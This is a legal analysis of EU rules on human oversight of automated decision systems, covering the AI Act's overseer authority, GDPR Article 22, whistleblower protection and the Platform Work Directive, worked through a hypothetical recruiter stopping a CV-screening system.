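A provider that breaches Article 14 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. The 2026 amendment extends this to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the amendment lowers the maximum fine from €15 million to €3 million. National authorities can also issue warnings or use other non-monetary measures.

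An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button is missing, but proving that a provider failed to enable awareness of automation bias is much harder. Laux and Ruschemeier note that awareness is a state of mind, and that a single bad decision rarely shows bias. Courts would probably have to rely on expert witnesses, who could check time stamps, for example, to see whether an overseer had approved decisions too quickly to have read them.

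It is often unclear what the right decision would have been. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier borrow from other researchers, a hiring system's provider treats selection as fair if each group's success rate is at least 80 per cent of the best group's. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below the provider's threshold. An overseer could still conclude that the selection was fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind her to that threshold. If she lets the result stand, an investigator would struggle to tell whether she deferred to the system or made her own judgment.

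Provider and deployer may also answer to different authorities. If a company builds a hiring screener on a general-purpose AI model from its own corporate group, the amended Act generally puts the provider under the Commission's AI Office, while an unrelated deployer stays under national supervision. A recruiter's complaint that the screener has no stop button would then go to the AI Office, while any complaint under the Act that her manager forbids her to press a working button would go to the national authority.

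## Whether an AI Act overseer can stop a system against the employer's wishes

Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires deployers to give their overseers "authority". A recruiter who complains that her manager forbids her to press a working stop button would have to rely mainly on that word. The Act does not define it and has no rule for settling a disagreement between an overseer and her manager.

The word "authority" has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, the recruiter has authority only if her decision to stop the screener stands even when her employer objects. A company that overrules her or punishes her for stopping the system breaks the Act by denying her the authority it must provide. On the weak reading, she has the ordinary authority of an employee, like a bank clerk who may approve loans of up to €20,000. The company delegates this authority and can limit or withdraw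 it, and a manager who reverses her decision is using the same authority at a higher level.

### The text and the commentary

The Act lists authority separately from competence and training, so an overseer needs more than skill. The recital explaining Article 26, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, refers to "authority to properly fulfil those tasks", which include oversight. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to interrupt the system. If the recruiter needs permission to do so, she arguably lacks the authority for part of her job. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a study of how the Act applies to AI agents, similarly interprets the authority in Article 26 as authority "to take appropriate action when needed".

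Baum and Laux's proposed definition of a human overseer also favours the strong reading. It requires the person to be prepared for the role and in a position to intervene, so as to substantially reduce the system's risks. A recruiter whose manager cancels every stop within ten minutes would not meet it.

Article 26(3) protects the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources only "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". The company can choose which recruiter oversees the screening system and on which days. The recruiter's manager would cite the same freedom to overrule her, but it is much less clear that it lets the company cancel an oversight measure.

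A company might go further and claim that Article 26(2) lets it run its screener unsupervised. Taken literally, the paragraph governs whom a deployer must choose if it arranges oversight, and no sentence in the Act plainly obliges it to arrange any. Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at the Polish firm Wardyński & Partners, considers this argument in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*. He calls the missing sentence "an essential defect" of the Act but rejects the claim. Article 26(1) obliges deployers to follow the provider's instructions, which must describe the oversight measures. Article 27 requires some deployers to describe how they will implement oversight, which would make little sense if oversight were optional. In his view, companies must carry out the provider's measures but can choose how.

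By this argument, overseers might also get power from the provider's instructions, not just from the word "authority". If the instructions allow only the assigned overseer to restart the screener after a stop, a manager who restarts it would breach Article 26(1), even if the weak reading of "authority" is correct. Few providers will want to annoy their customers with such a clause, but one that worries about its own liability might include it.

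The weak reading has good arguments too. Article 26(5) places the duty to suspend a risky system on the deployer. If the overseer had the last word on stopping, one might expect the drafters to have mentioned her there. This is not decisive, because the company would still need a duty to suspend when its overseer had missed the problem. The principle behind the Act doesn't settle whose decision should prevail either. Wojdyło describes it as making humans "the final arbiter on how these systems are used", but the manager who orders a restart is also human, so the recruiter would need a separate rule that ranks her above her boss.

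The European Parliament asked for something closer to that rule in a resolution of December 2025, published on EUR-Lex. The resolution called for a new law on algorithmic management, meaning software that monitors workers or makes decisions about them. Those responsible for oversight would have the necessary authority, "including the authority to override automated decisions". The recruiter's lawyer could argue that those words spell out what authority already means, while the company's lawyer could argue that Parliament would not have needed to add them if that were so. The resolution also asks for protection from retaliation for "workers exercising their rights". That might not cover an overseer who stops a system, because she is carrying out a task for her employer rather than exercising her own rights.

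Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, report that Roxana Mînzatu, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, hoped the Commission would adopt its proposal for a Quality Jobs Act, with a chapter on algorithmic management, in early December 2026. Aloisi and De Stefano want the chapter to include a duty to suspend harmful systems and an enforceable right to independent human review. The duty to suspend would again fall on the employer, so the overseer's position would depend on how the chapter defines her role.

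A court would probably settle between the two readings. A standing rule that the recruiter must ask before stopping the system looks like a breach, because it removes her authority in advance. A single reversal by a manager who has heard her reasons and can answer them is probably lawful. The weak reading is hardest to defend when the employer punishes the overseer. A company can withdraw authority it has delegated, but if it disciplines people for using that authority honestly, the next overseer will not have it in practice.

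How much power the overseer needs may also depend on the harm. Wojdyło imagines a system that watches several thousand students during an exam and removes those it suspects of cheating. A removed student cannot sit the exam again. Wojdyło argues that a later correction would therefore be useless, so someone must be able to examine each removal before it happens. A rejected job applicant can still get an interview later, but probably not once the company has filled the post. Making the overseer wait for her manager is harder to defend when a decision is closer to being final.

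None of this binds the logistics company before December 2027. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* concludes that, until then, contracts will determine whether the human fallback is real, if anything does. Article 2(11) of the Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also lets member states keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, or allow collective agreements that do the same. A state could therefore give overseers a protected right to stop a system without waiting for the EU.

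### Orders and dismissal

Employment contracts throughout the EU give the employer a right to direct the work. An employee who refuses a lawful instruction risks a warning and then dismissal, or in serious cases dismissal without notice. She does not generally have to obey an unlawful one. But whether an order to restart the screener is lawful depends partly on what "authority" means in Article 26, so employment law alone does not settle whether the recruiter may refuse. She has to decide that same morning, although a labour court may take a year to rule on the question.

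Germany's Federal Labour Court reduced this kind of risk in 2017. An employee had refused a transfer from Dortmund to Berlin, and his employer dismissed him. The court held that employees need not follow an unreasonable instruction, even while they wait for a judge to rule on it. But if the judge finds the instruction reasonable, the refusal was a breach of contract from the beginning.

German law also forbids employers to disadvantage employees for exercising their rights in a permissible way. On the strong reading, a recruiter could argue that she exercised such a right by stopping the screener. Her employer would answer that Article 26 gives her no right, because it is worded as a duty on the deployer. I doubt a first-instance court would find this easy, and courts in different countries may well disagree until the EU's Court of Justice rules.

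### Whistleblowers and workers in danger

The EU's Whistleblowing Directive (2019/1937) protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn about through work. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation". This protection did not automatically cover reports about the AI Act until 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

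The protection is fairly strong on paper. According to Koivula and Koch's guide for potential whistleblowers, the directive prohibits dismissal, demotion, disciplinary measures and transfers of duties if a report prompts them and they cause unjustified harm. The employer must prove that its action was unrelated to the report. Remedies include reinstatement and back pay. The recruiter can report inside the company, to a public authority or to both, and the directive also protects colleagues who help her. But national laws are uneven, and Koivula and Koch cite a 2024 Commission report that found several states needed to improve their protection against retaliation.

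The directive protects someone whose report turns out to be wrong, as long as she had reasonable cause to believe that the information was true and that it showed a breach the directive covers. The uncertainty about "authority" is therefore much less of a risk to the recruiter when she reports than when she refuses an order. If she reports that her manager has unlawfully overruled her, and a court later adopts the weak reading, she should still be protected for the report, but if she was dismissed for refusing to restart the screener on the same grounds, the dismissal may have been lawful.

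The EU Whistleblower Directive protects workers for reporting, and pressing a stop button or refusing to restart a system is not a report. An employer can accept an overseer's complaint, promise to investigate it, and still discipline her for disobeying an order to restart the system. If five recruiters together report a system and refuse to restart it, the directive protects each of them only for the report.

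EU workplace safety law protects some people who stop working. Under Article 8 of Directive 89/391, an employer may not disadvantage workers who leave their workstation because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. It also may not ask them to resume work while a serious and imminent danger remains, except in exceptional cases and with good reason. Workers who cannot reach their superior must be able to take steps against such a danger to themselves or others, and they are protected if they do, unless they act carelessly.

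If the logistics company also used AI to steer driverless forklifts, and one began failing to stop for people in its path, Article 8 would let a warehouse worker leave the aisle and, if no supervisor answered, try to stop the machine. The CV screener puts nobody in physical danger. The applicant who loses a job is at home, and the recruiter can phone her manager, so a court would be very unlikely to extend Article 8 to the recruiter.

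The directive also protects employees whom the employer designates to handle workplace safety from any disadvantage because of that work. The AI Act has no equivalent protection for the people it requires employers to put in charge of oversight.

### Data protection officers and pilots

The GDPR requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who has the independence that an AI overseer lacks. Under Article 38(3), the organisation must ensure that the officer receives no instructions on how to carry out the role's tasks, and it may not dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

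Member states can strengthen this protection. In *Leistritz* (2022), a German company dismissed its data protection officer, saying it was restructuring and would outsource the job. German law allows such a dismissal only for just cause, even when the reason is unrelated to the officer's work. The Court of Justice accepted this stricter rule as long as it did not undermine the GDPR's aims. A dismissal without just cause has no legal effect in Germany, so the officer's protection is an immunity in Hohfeld's sense.

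The officer must also avoid conflicts of interest. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a conflict may exist if the officer's other duties involve deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. A hiring manager would struggle to pass that test for recruitment data, but the AI Act does not prevent the same manager from overseeing the screener. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a checklist question on who is responsible for oversight, with the developer, the recruiter or another designated role as possible answers.

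Despite this independence, the data protection officer has no veto. The officer's tasks are to inform, advise, monitor compliance and deal with the data protection authority. If the officer advises against using the screener, the company can still use it. The strong reading of Article 26 would give the recruiter the power over the decision that the officer lacks, but not the explicit protection that the officer has under the GDPR.

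An aircraft commander has much more control than an AI Act overseer. Article 26 leaves open whether the employer can overrule the overseer, whereas the EU's rules of the air give the pilot-in-command "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft while in command". If the captain decides to divert to Lyon because a passenger is sick, the airline's operations centre can point out that the diversion will cost €40,000, but it cannot lawfully overrule the decision.

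The commander's authority lasts only for the flight. If a captain refuses to take off in icy weather, the airline may find another who will, though the replacement must also decide independently. Once the aircraft is in the air, the airline cannot replace the captain. By contrast, the recruiter's manager can replace her at any moment, because the screener can keep running without her.

EU aviation rules on working hours let commanders adjust a crew's duty and rest periods in unforeseen circumstances, and require airlines to have a "non-punitive process" for using that discretion. A similar requirement in Article 26 of the AI Act would settle much of the argument over whether employers can punish overseers.

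### A Tuesday in November 2028

Suppose the logistics company's screener first came onto the market in spring 2028, so the Act's high-risk rules apply to it. The provider's instructions allow the overseer to stop the system but do not cover restarts, and the company has no written rule on restarts either.

Suppose a recruiter overseeing an AI screening system finds that it has rejected 57 of the last 60 applicants with long gaps in their work history, including nine she would have interviewed, and she stops it. Nobody has breached anything at this point, because the power to stop the system comes with her role. A company rule requiring her to ask first would probably breach Article 26(2), and she could complain about it to the market surveillance authority without waiting for a dispute.

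At 9.40, she sends her findings through the company's internal reporting channel, which Koivula and Koch note is mandatory for organisations with at least 50 employees, and copies in her manager. The company must now consider Article 26(5), which requires it to suspend use and report the risk if it has merely "reason to consider" that the system "may" present one. The Act defines risk to include potential harm to fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose. Gaps caused by illness or parental leave may point to discrimination on grounds of disability or sex. Because the screener is off, the company has not yet breached the duty to suspend.

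The overseer's manager orders her to restart the screener at 11.00. If the evidence meets the test in Article 26(5), keeping the screener running breaches the Act on both readings of "authority". This is probably her best argument, since she does not need to show that her own decision was final. If the evidence falls short, the order breaches the Act only on the strong reading, under Article 26(2).

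She can report the order to the national authority as a whistleblower, or complain under Article 85, which is open to anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports, but only from people professionally connected to providers of general-purpose models or of systems that its AI Office supervises. A recruiter who works for an ordinary deployer would normally have to go to the national authority.

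Suing to keep the screener off would be harder, because Article 26 does not expressly let an overseer bring a claim. Her lawyer could cite *Muñoz* (2002), in which the Court of Justice held that a fruit trader must be able to sue a competitor for breaching quality standards in an EU regulation. Whether an employee could use Article 26 in the same way is an open question, and a court would not settle it within hours.

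She refuses at 11.15, and the manager restarts the screener himself five minutes later. If the order was unlawful, she had good grounds to refuse. If it was lawful, she has breached her contract and he can give her a warning. If she also stops overseeing the system, and neither the manager nor anyone else with the necessary competence, training and authority takes over, the company is running a high-risk system without an overseer. On Wojdyło's interpretation, that breaches Article 26 even if the weak reading of "authority" is correct.

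At 13.00, the manager moves her to onboarding new staff and gives the oversight role to a colleague who took the same training. The company has filled the gap within two hours and, on the weak reading, again complies with Article 26(2). On the strong reading, it has punished an overseer for using her authority and shown her replacement that the same could happen to them.

She may also have a claim in the labour court, because a transfer of duties can count as retaliation. She made her report 80 minutes before the restart order, and the company must prove that it did not move her because of the report. It will argue that it moved her for disobeying an instruction. The court would have to separate two motives that arose from the same disagreement on the same morning. If she had refused first and reported later, the company's account would be much easier to believe.

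The rejection emails go out at 17.00, and one reaches the forklift driver who had been ill for a year. He can complain to the authority and, if the rejection significantly affects him, ask the company to explain the screener's role in it. If his illness amounts to a disability, he can also sue for discrimination. The recruiter's list of 57 rejections might be his best evidence, but although the company must tell him that it used a high-risk system, that duty doesn't require it to say that the system's overseer objected. The EU had planned an AI Liability Directive to adapt court procedure to the difficulty of proving such cases, but the Commission withdrew it from its work programme in February 2025, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes.

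Over the following weeks, the market surveillance authority could investigate and order the company to correct the problem. According to the figures in Standard Intelligence's *Deployer Handbook*, breaches of Article 26 carry the same maximum fine as breaches of Article 14. The authority's powers took effect in August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that enforcement depends on each member state having set up its authority. The Act does not empower the authority to give the recruiter her old job back, which is a matter for the labour court. The company must acknowledge her internal report within seven days but has three months to give her feedback, and it will probably have filled the four hundred Christmas posts by then.

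## What Article 22 of the GDPR gives the person decided about

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so the forklift driver can challenge his rejection without waiting for the recruiter or for December 2027. If the screener alone rejected him, the company may have broken the law, or it may have to assign a human to his case if he asks. The article gives the recruiter no comparable rights, even if she is the human who reads his file.

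### The rule, the exceptions and the safeguards

Under Article 22(1), people have the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling someone's housing benefit has a legal effect. Rejecting a job application usually does not change the applicant's legal position, but the GDPR's recitals list online recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online credit application as examples of significant effects.

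In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the EU's Court of Justice read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, although its wording suggests a right that people have to claim. An organisation can therefore breach it even if nobody objects. The driver's rejection can be unlawful even if he has never heard of the screener.

The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

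The logistics company would probably try the contract exception. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), which the EU's data protection authorities wrote together, accept that full automation may be necessary when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications and cannot practically draw up a shortlist without it. A company with 900 applicants for its 400 posts would find that argument much harder to make, because its recruiters could read the CVs.

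Consent is a poor basis for hiring decisions, since an applicant who thinks that refusing will cost him the job is not choosing freely. The legal exception requires a specific law that contains suitable safeguards. Under all three exceptions, a fully automated decision may not rest on sensitive data, such as health data, without explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. If the driver's CV explains his gap by mentioning his illness and the screener uses that information, the company must meet this condition as well.

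An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The driver could therefore write that he was ill for a year, has recovered and holds a valid forklift licence, and ask for a person to review the decision.

The company has one month to tell him what it has done about his request, and can extend this by two months if requests are complex or numerous. Article 22 does not suspend the rejection in the meantime or guarantee a different result.

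### The reviewer works for the company

Article 22(3) describes the safeguard as human intervention "on the part of the controller", meaning the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The person who intervenes therefore acts for the company whose decision the driver is contesting.

The guidelines require this person to have the authority and competence to change the decision. That sounds like the "authority" in Article 26 of the AI Act, and a recruiter might hope to use it the same way against her manager. But if she decides to interview the driver and the manager reads the file and reverses her, a human has still decided, and Article 22 does not distinguish between the recruiter and the manager.

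But if the recruiter were under a standing order to confirm every score, she would have no authority to change anything, and the driver could complain that he never received real human intervention. She could not enforce Article 22 herself, though, and it does not protect reviewers from reprisal. Her review also covers only one applicant at a time. Even if his file leads her to the fault that caused dozens of other rejections, the article gives her no power to stop the screener.

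Reviewers as a group matter more where none of the exceptions applies, because the company then needs a human in every significant decision. If all its recruiters stayed at home, it could not lawfully let the screener send out rejections by itself, so the prohibition works rather like a requirement for sign-off. But no particular person has to sign off. The manager can read the files himself or bring in agency staff, as long as they consider each case properly. If the company can rely on the contract exception, it needs reviewers only for applicants who ask for human review.

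### Adding a human to avoid the article

Because Article 22 covers only *solely* automated decisions, an organisation can avoid it by involving a person. If the recruiter seriously considers the driver's application before rejecting it, the driver has had a human decision and loses the article's right to demand another. That exchange is fair, but a company may want the legal benefit of human involvement without paying for the time it takes.

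Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than token. The reviewer must be able to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A recruiter who approves 400 rejections in an hour spends an average of nine seconds on each, which is hardly enough time to open the CV. How often she overrules the screening system is weaker evidence of whether her oversight is meaningful, because a good system may need few corrections and a careless reviewer could make some at random.

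The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a more elaborate arrangement in April 2023. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said specialist staff investigated such cases and two of them had to agree before it closed an account. The district court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not explained its reviewers' qualifications.

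Two signatures were therefore not enough without evidence of what the signatories had done. Uber had to supply that evidence, which mattered because a driver who receives a message closing his account cannot tell how long anyone spent on his case.

In related rulings the same day, the court treated other decisions by ride-hailing companies as automated too, including Uber's allocation of rides and the fraud scores and earnings profiles that its competitor Ola used. A decision can thus affect someone significantly without ending the working relationship. (The Platform Work Directive's right to human review is separate.)

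### Scores that other people rely on

The *SCHUFA* judgment ruled out another way of avoiding Article 22. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency. When she asked the agency for information about her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting of the factors secret and said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

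She had little to contest because the bank that made the decision did not know how SCHUFA had calculated her score, and SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The national court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

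The judgment does not specify how much reliance on a score counts as strong. A recruiter who rejects nearly everyone with a score below 60 would seem to be in the bank's position, while one who uses the score to decide which CVs to read first would not. The judgment also applies less directly to hiring software, because SCHUFA calculated scores for its own business, whereas a software firm often processes CVs only on an employer's instructions. In that case, the employer remains the controller and is responsible for both the score and the rejection.

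The Court has not directly settled what happens when one company produces the score and employs the person who follows it. The purpose of *SCHUFA*, to prevent gaps in protection, supports treating that score as the decision too. The company could reply that there is no gap, because the applicant can get all the information from one place, and that the only question should be whether its employee's involvement was meaningful. If the employee is a recruiter who confirms almost every score, both approaches probably lead to the same result.

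### The right to an explanation

The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who cannot tell what went wrong. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment was unfavourable. The customer relied on Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

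The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because most people could not use either. Explaining how different data would have changed the outcome might be enough. The forklift driver, for instance, could learn that he would have passed the screener if his gap had been under six months.

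If the scoring firm says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. In the same year, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not adequately explaining automated rejections of credit card applications.

People can also compare the explanations they receive. An applicant who learns that a career gap counted against him has a reason to complain, and if two hundred applicants get the same answer, they may have found the fault that the recruiter noticed from inside the company. Unlike the recruiter, they can publish it without risking a job there.

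### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the article in a package recorded in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework (Digital Omnibus)* (2025). That package is separate from the omnibus that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording, which would have replaced the statement of a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that organisations may make them, but only in the three cases that are already exceptions.

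*GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, objected that this moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The objection is understandable, but the loss would have been partly one of emphasis, because "only where" still forbids everything outside the list and the Court already reads the present article as a prohibition.

The Commission's change to the contract exception would have had more practical effect. It would have allowed full automation if the decision was necessary for a contract, "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". A regulator could then no longer object to full automation at the company with 900 applicants on the ground that its recruiters had time to read the CVs. The company would still have to show that the decision itself was necessary for the contract and, according to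 the accompanying recital, choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated systems.

The proposal did not change the three safeguards in Article 22(3). Applicants could still have demanded human intervention, but more companies could have waited for them to ask before involving a person. In practice, human judgment would have come after the decision instead of before it, and only for people who knew their rights and had the energy to write.

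The Council presidency's text of 20 February 2026 deleted the whole change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* welcomed the deletion and urged governments not to reopen the article. By 21 May, governments appear to have reopened at least the contract question. A recital in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) keeps the reference to a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but adds that an organisation may automate a decision even though a human could also make it. A recital is not a rule in itself, but courts use recitals to interpret words such as "necessary", so this one could achieve much of what the Commission wanted.

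The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations between the institutions can begin only when Parliament has settled its own position. Parliament's draft report of June 2026 largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reports in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament then paused its negotiations in December after disagreements within the EPP, its largest group. Until the institutions agree, the existing Article 22 applies unchanged.

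### The British replacement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since gone further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026.

A British employer no longer needs one of the three exceptions for most automated decisions. It can let an automated screener reject applicants on an ordinary legal basis, such as its legitimate interest in hiring efficiently. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data. The employer must give people information about every significant decision made without meaningful human involvement, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

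An applicant in the UK therefore has much the same right to human review of a decision as one in the EU, but a weaker claim to have a human make the decision in the first place. The British text is clearer in defining a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and it requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision. In the EU, the definition is still left to guidelines and courts.

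The Act also lets the government set by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement in particular cases. A minister could use this power to rule out nine-second reviews, or to declare that a light check is enough, which would take a whole class of decisions outside the safeguards.

### Ten thousand decisions

The right belongs to the people affected, so they might use it together, whatever the reviewers think. Suppose an organisation makes 10,000 automated decisions in a month under the contract exception, 5 per cent of the people contest theirs, and each review takes 20 minutes. The 500 reviews would take about 167 hours, or roughly a month's work for one full-time employee.

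| Share who contest | Reviews | Hours of work | Full-time staff to finish in one month | Full-time staff to finish in three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 167 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 25% | 2,500 | 833 | 5 | 2 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 3,333 | 21 | 7 |

(The staffing figures assume 160 working hours a month.)

If a reviewer costs €40 an hour, contesting 5 per cent of the decisions costs the organisation about €6,700. The logistics company in the earlier example loses more than that in a single day with its screener off. If everyone contested, the reviews would cost about €133,000, the same as having people make all the decisions by hand at the same speed. A campaign can therefore take away the organisation's savings from automation, but it can't cost the organisation much more than that.

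Surprise could make the campaign more effective, because an organisation that has laid off most of its recruiters cannot train twenty-one new ones in a fortnight. However, the GDPR lets the organisation extend the deadline when requests are numerous. If it still fails to answer, it risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Its original decisions stand while people wait, so the campaign does not cause a standstill as a strike can.

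If the organisation cut each review to two minutes, the total would fall from 167 hours to 17, but people contesting decisions could cite the short reviews as evidence that they had not received meaningful intervention.

Getting 5 per cent of people to act may be difficult. Rejected applicants are strangers to one another, and most will have moved on to the next vacancy. Drivers who use the same app, or tenants of the same housing company, have more reason to cooperate and can share a template letter.

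### When a campaign becomes an abuse

An organisation may charge for or refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", in particular because they are repetitive, but it has to prove that they are. Five hundred people who each contest their own decision once are not making repetitive requests, even if their letters all use the same wording.

A large number of requests is weak proof of abuse, even when one person made them all. In *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (C-416/23, 2025), a man had sent the Austrian authority 77 complaints in about 20 months. The Court of Justice held that the authority could not treat the complaints as excessive for their number alone and had to show an abusive intention. The case concerned complaints to a regulator, but the rule on requests to companies uses the same wording.

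Ride-hailing drivers have already tried making data access requests collectively. Uber and Ola argued that the drivers were abusing the right of access because their union wanted the information for its own purposes. The Amsterdam district court rejected that argument in 2021.

The Digital Omnibus could make such campaigns riskier. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data, and a union seeking evidence about pay could easily have been refused on that ground. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of their opinion, the EU's data protection regulators replied that the test should instead be whether the requester has an abusive intention, because the GDPR also protects other rights. The Council moved towards the regulators' position in February.

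Its May text gives examples of abusive intention and appears to apply the idea to any right under the GDPR. One example is sending large numbers of near-identical requests with the sole intent of harming the organisation. Another is offering to withdraw a request "in return for some form of benefit", which closely describes bargaining. A union that helped 500 drivers contest their fares because it thought the fares were wrong should be safe. But if it offered to withdraw the requests in exchange for a pay rise, the company could cite that offer as its reason for refusing them all.

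The same text would extend this approach to complaints made to data protection authorities. Turki (2026) reports on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page that, according to a European Trade Union Institute study, the Commission's package is likely to weaken employees' data rights.

### Acting through an organisation

Under Article 80, people can authorise a non-profit body to complain to a data protection authority or go to court for them, and to claim compensation where national law allows. The body must have public-interest aims and be active in data protection. A specialised group such as the one that supported the Uber drivers easily meets these requirements, but an ordinary trade union may have to argue that it does. French law removes this doubt by letting representative unions bring data protection group actions for the people they represent.

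Article 80 does not list the request for human intervention itself among the rights such a body can exercise. The 500 people would still have to contest their decisions individually, or appoint someone to write for them under general national law.

Member states can also let non-profit bodies act without anyone's authorisation, and the Court of Justice upheld a German rule of this kind for consumer associations in *Meta Platforms Ireland* (C-319/20, 2022). The EU's Representative Actions Directive adds collective claims for breaches of the GDPR, but only for consumers. It could help people who were refused a loan by a bank's software, but probably not the forklift driver, because he was looking for work.

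A court case of this kind can have wider effects than any number of reviews. If the claimants show that the company's human reviewers are nominal and that no exception applies, every rejection the screener has sent was unlawful, including those that nobody contested. A court could order the company to stop, and a data protection authority can ban the processing. Compensation could also exceed the cost of reviews. At €300 each, 500 successful claimants would receive €150,000 in total, although each would have to prove damage and not just a breach.

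Such an order would stop the screener against the company's wishes, which the recruiter could not do, but it would come too late for a seasonal vacancy. The Uber drivers went to court in 2020 and did not win their appeal until April 2023.

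## Human decisions and review under the EU Platform Work Directive

The Amsterdam drivers' case depended on whether Uber's staff had played a real part in closing their accounts. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, goes further. It requires a human to make such decisions, and it lets the worker demand an explanation and a review even when a human has made the decision. Giving a person a real say takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but not outside the directive's review rules, which also cover decisions that software only supports. The directive's oversight rules protect self-employed couriers as well as employees.

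### Who may close an account

Under Article 10(5), a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. This is a sign-off power, so if software flags a courier for fraud and nobody decides her case, she keeps working. The platform can't block her automatically and have someone review the case later, because even a temporary block is a suspension. The article has no exception for emergencies. If a ride-hailing company wants to suspend a driver at 3 a.m. after an accusation of assault, a person must be on duty to make the decision.

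According to the directive's recitals, restricting an account includes any limit on a person's ability to work through it, such as reduced access to assignments. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully cut riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike, as Simet and Bacciarelli recount. Under the directive, a human would arguably have to make each such decision. Platforms will probably reply that ranking riders for shifts is ordinary allocation, which software may still do, and the directive doesn't clearly distinguish allocation from restriction.

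The person who decides whether to close an account will normally be the platform's own employee. Article 10(5) requires only that the decision be taken by "a human being", who need not be independent of the managers who want the account closed. If a reviewer declines to close it, her manager can read the file and close it himself, and the platform has still complied because a human took the decision.

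Reviewers can also block only the removal of workers. Software can keep offering orders and setting prices without anyone's approval. If every reviewer stopped working, deliveries would continue, and the platform would lose only its ability to remove people.

### Overriding the software and keeping the job

Article 10(2) requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee automated decisions effectively. Like overseers under the AI Act, these people must have the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Directive expressly extends that authority to "overriding automated decisions". Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise treat them badly for doing their job.

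The recruiter in the CV-screening example had neither of these guarantees in writing, so she had to rely on her whistleblowing report when her manager moved her to other work. A platform overseer who was moved to answering customer emails after overriding fifty closures could rely directly on the national law implementing Article 10(2), even if she had not reported anything.

The overseer can override the software, but Article 10 does not stop a human superior from overruling her, and she cannot switch the system off. If oversight reveals a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that have infringed workers' rights, Article 10(3) requires the platform to take the steps necessary to prevent more such decisions, including, if appropriate, changing the system or ending its use. The overseer's findings can trigger this duty, but the platform chooses which steps to take.

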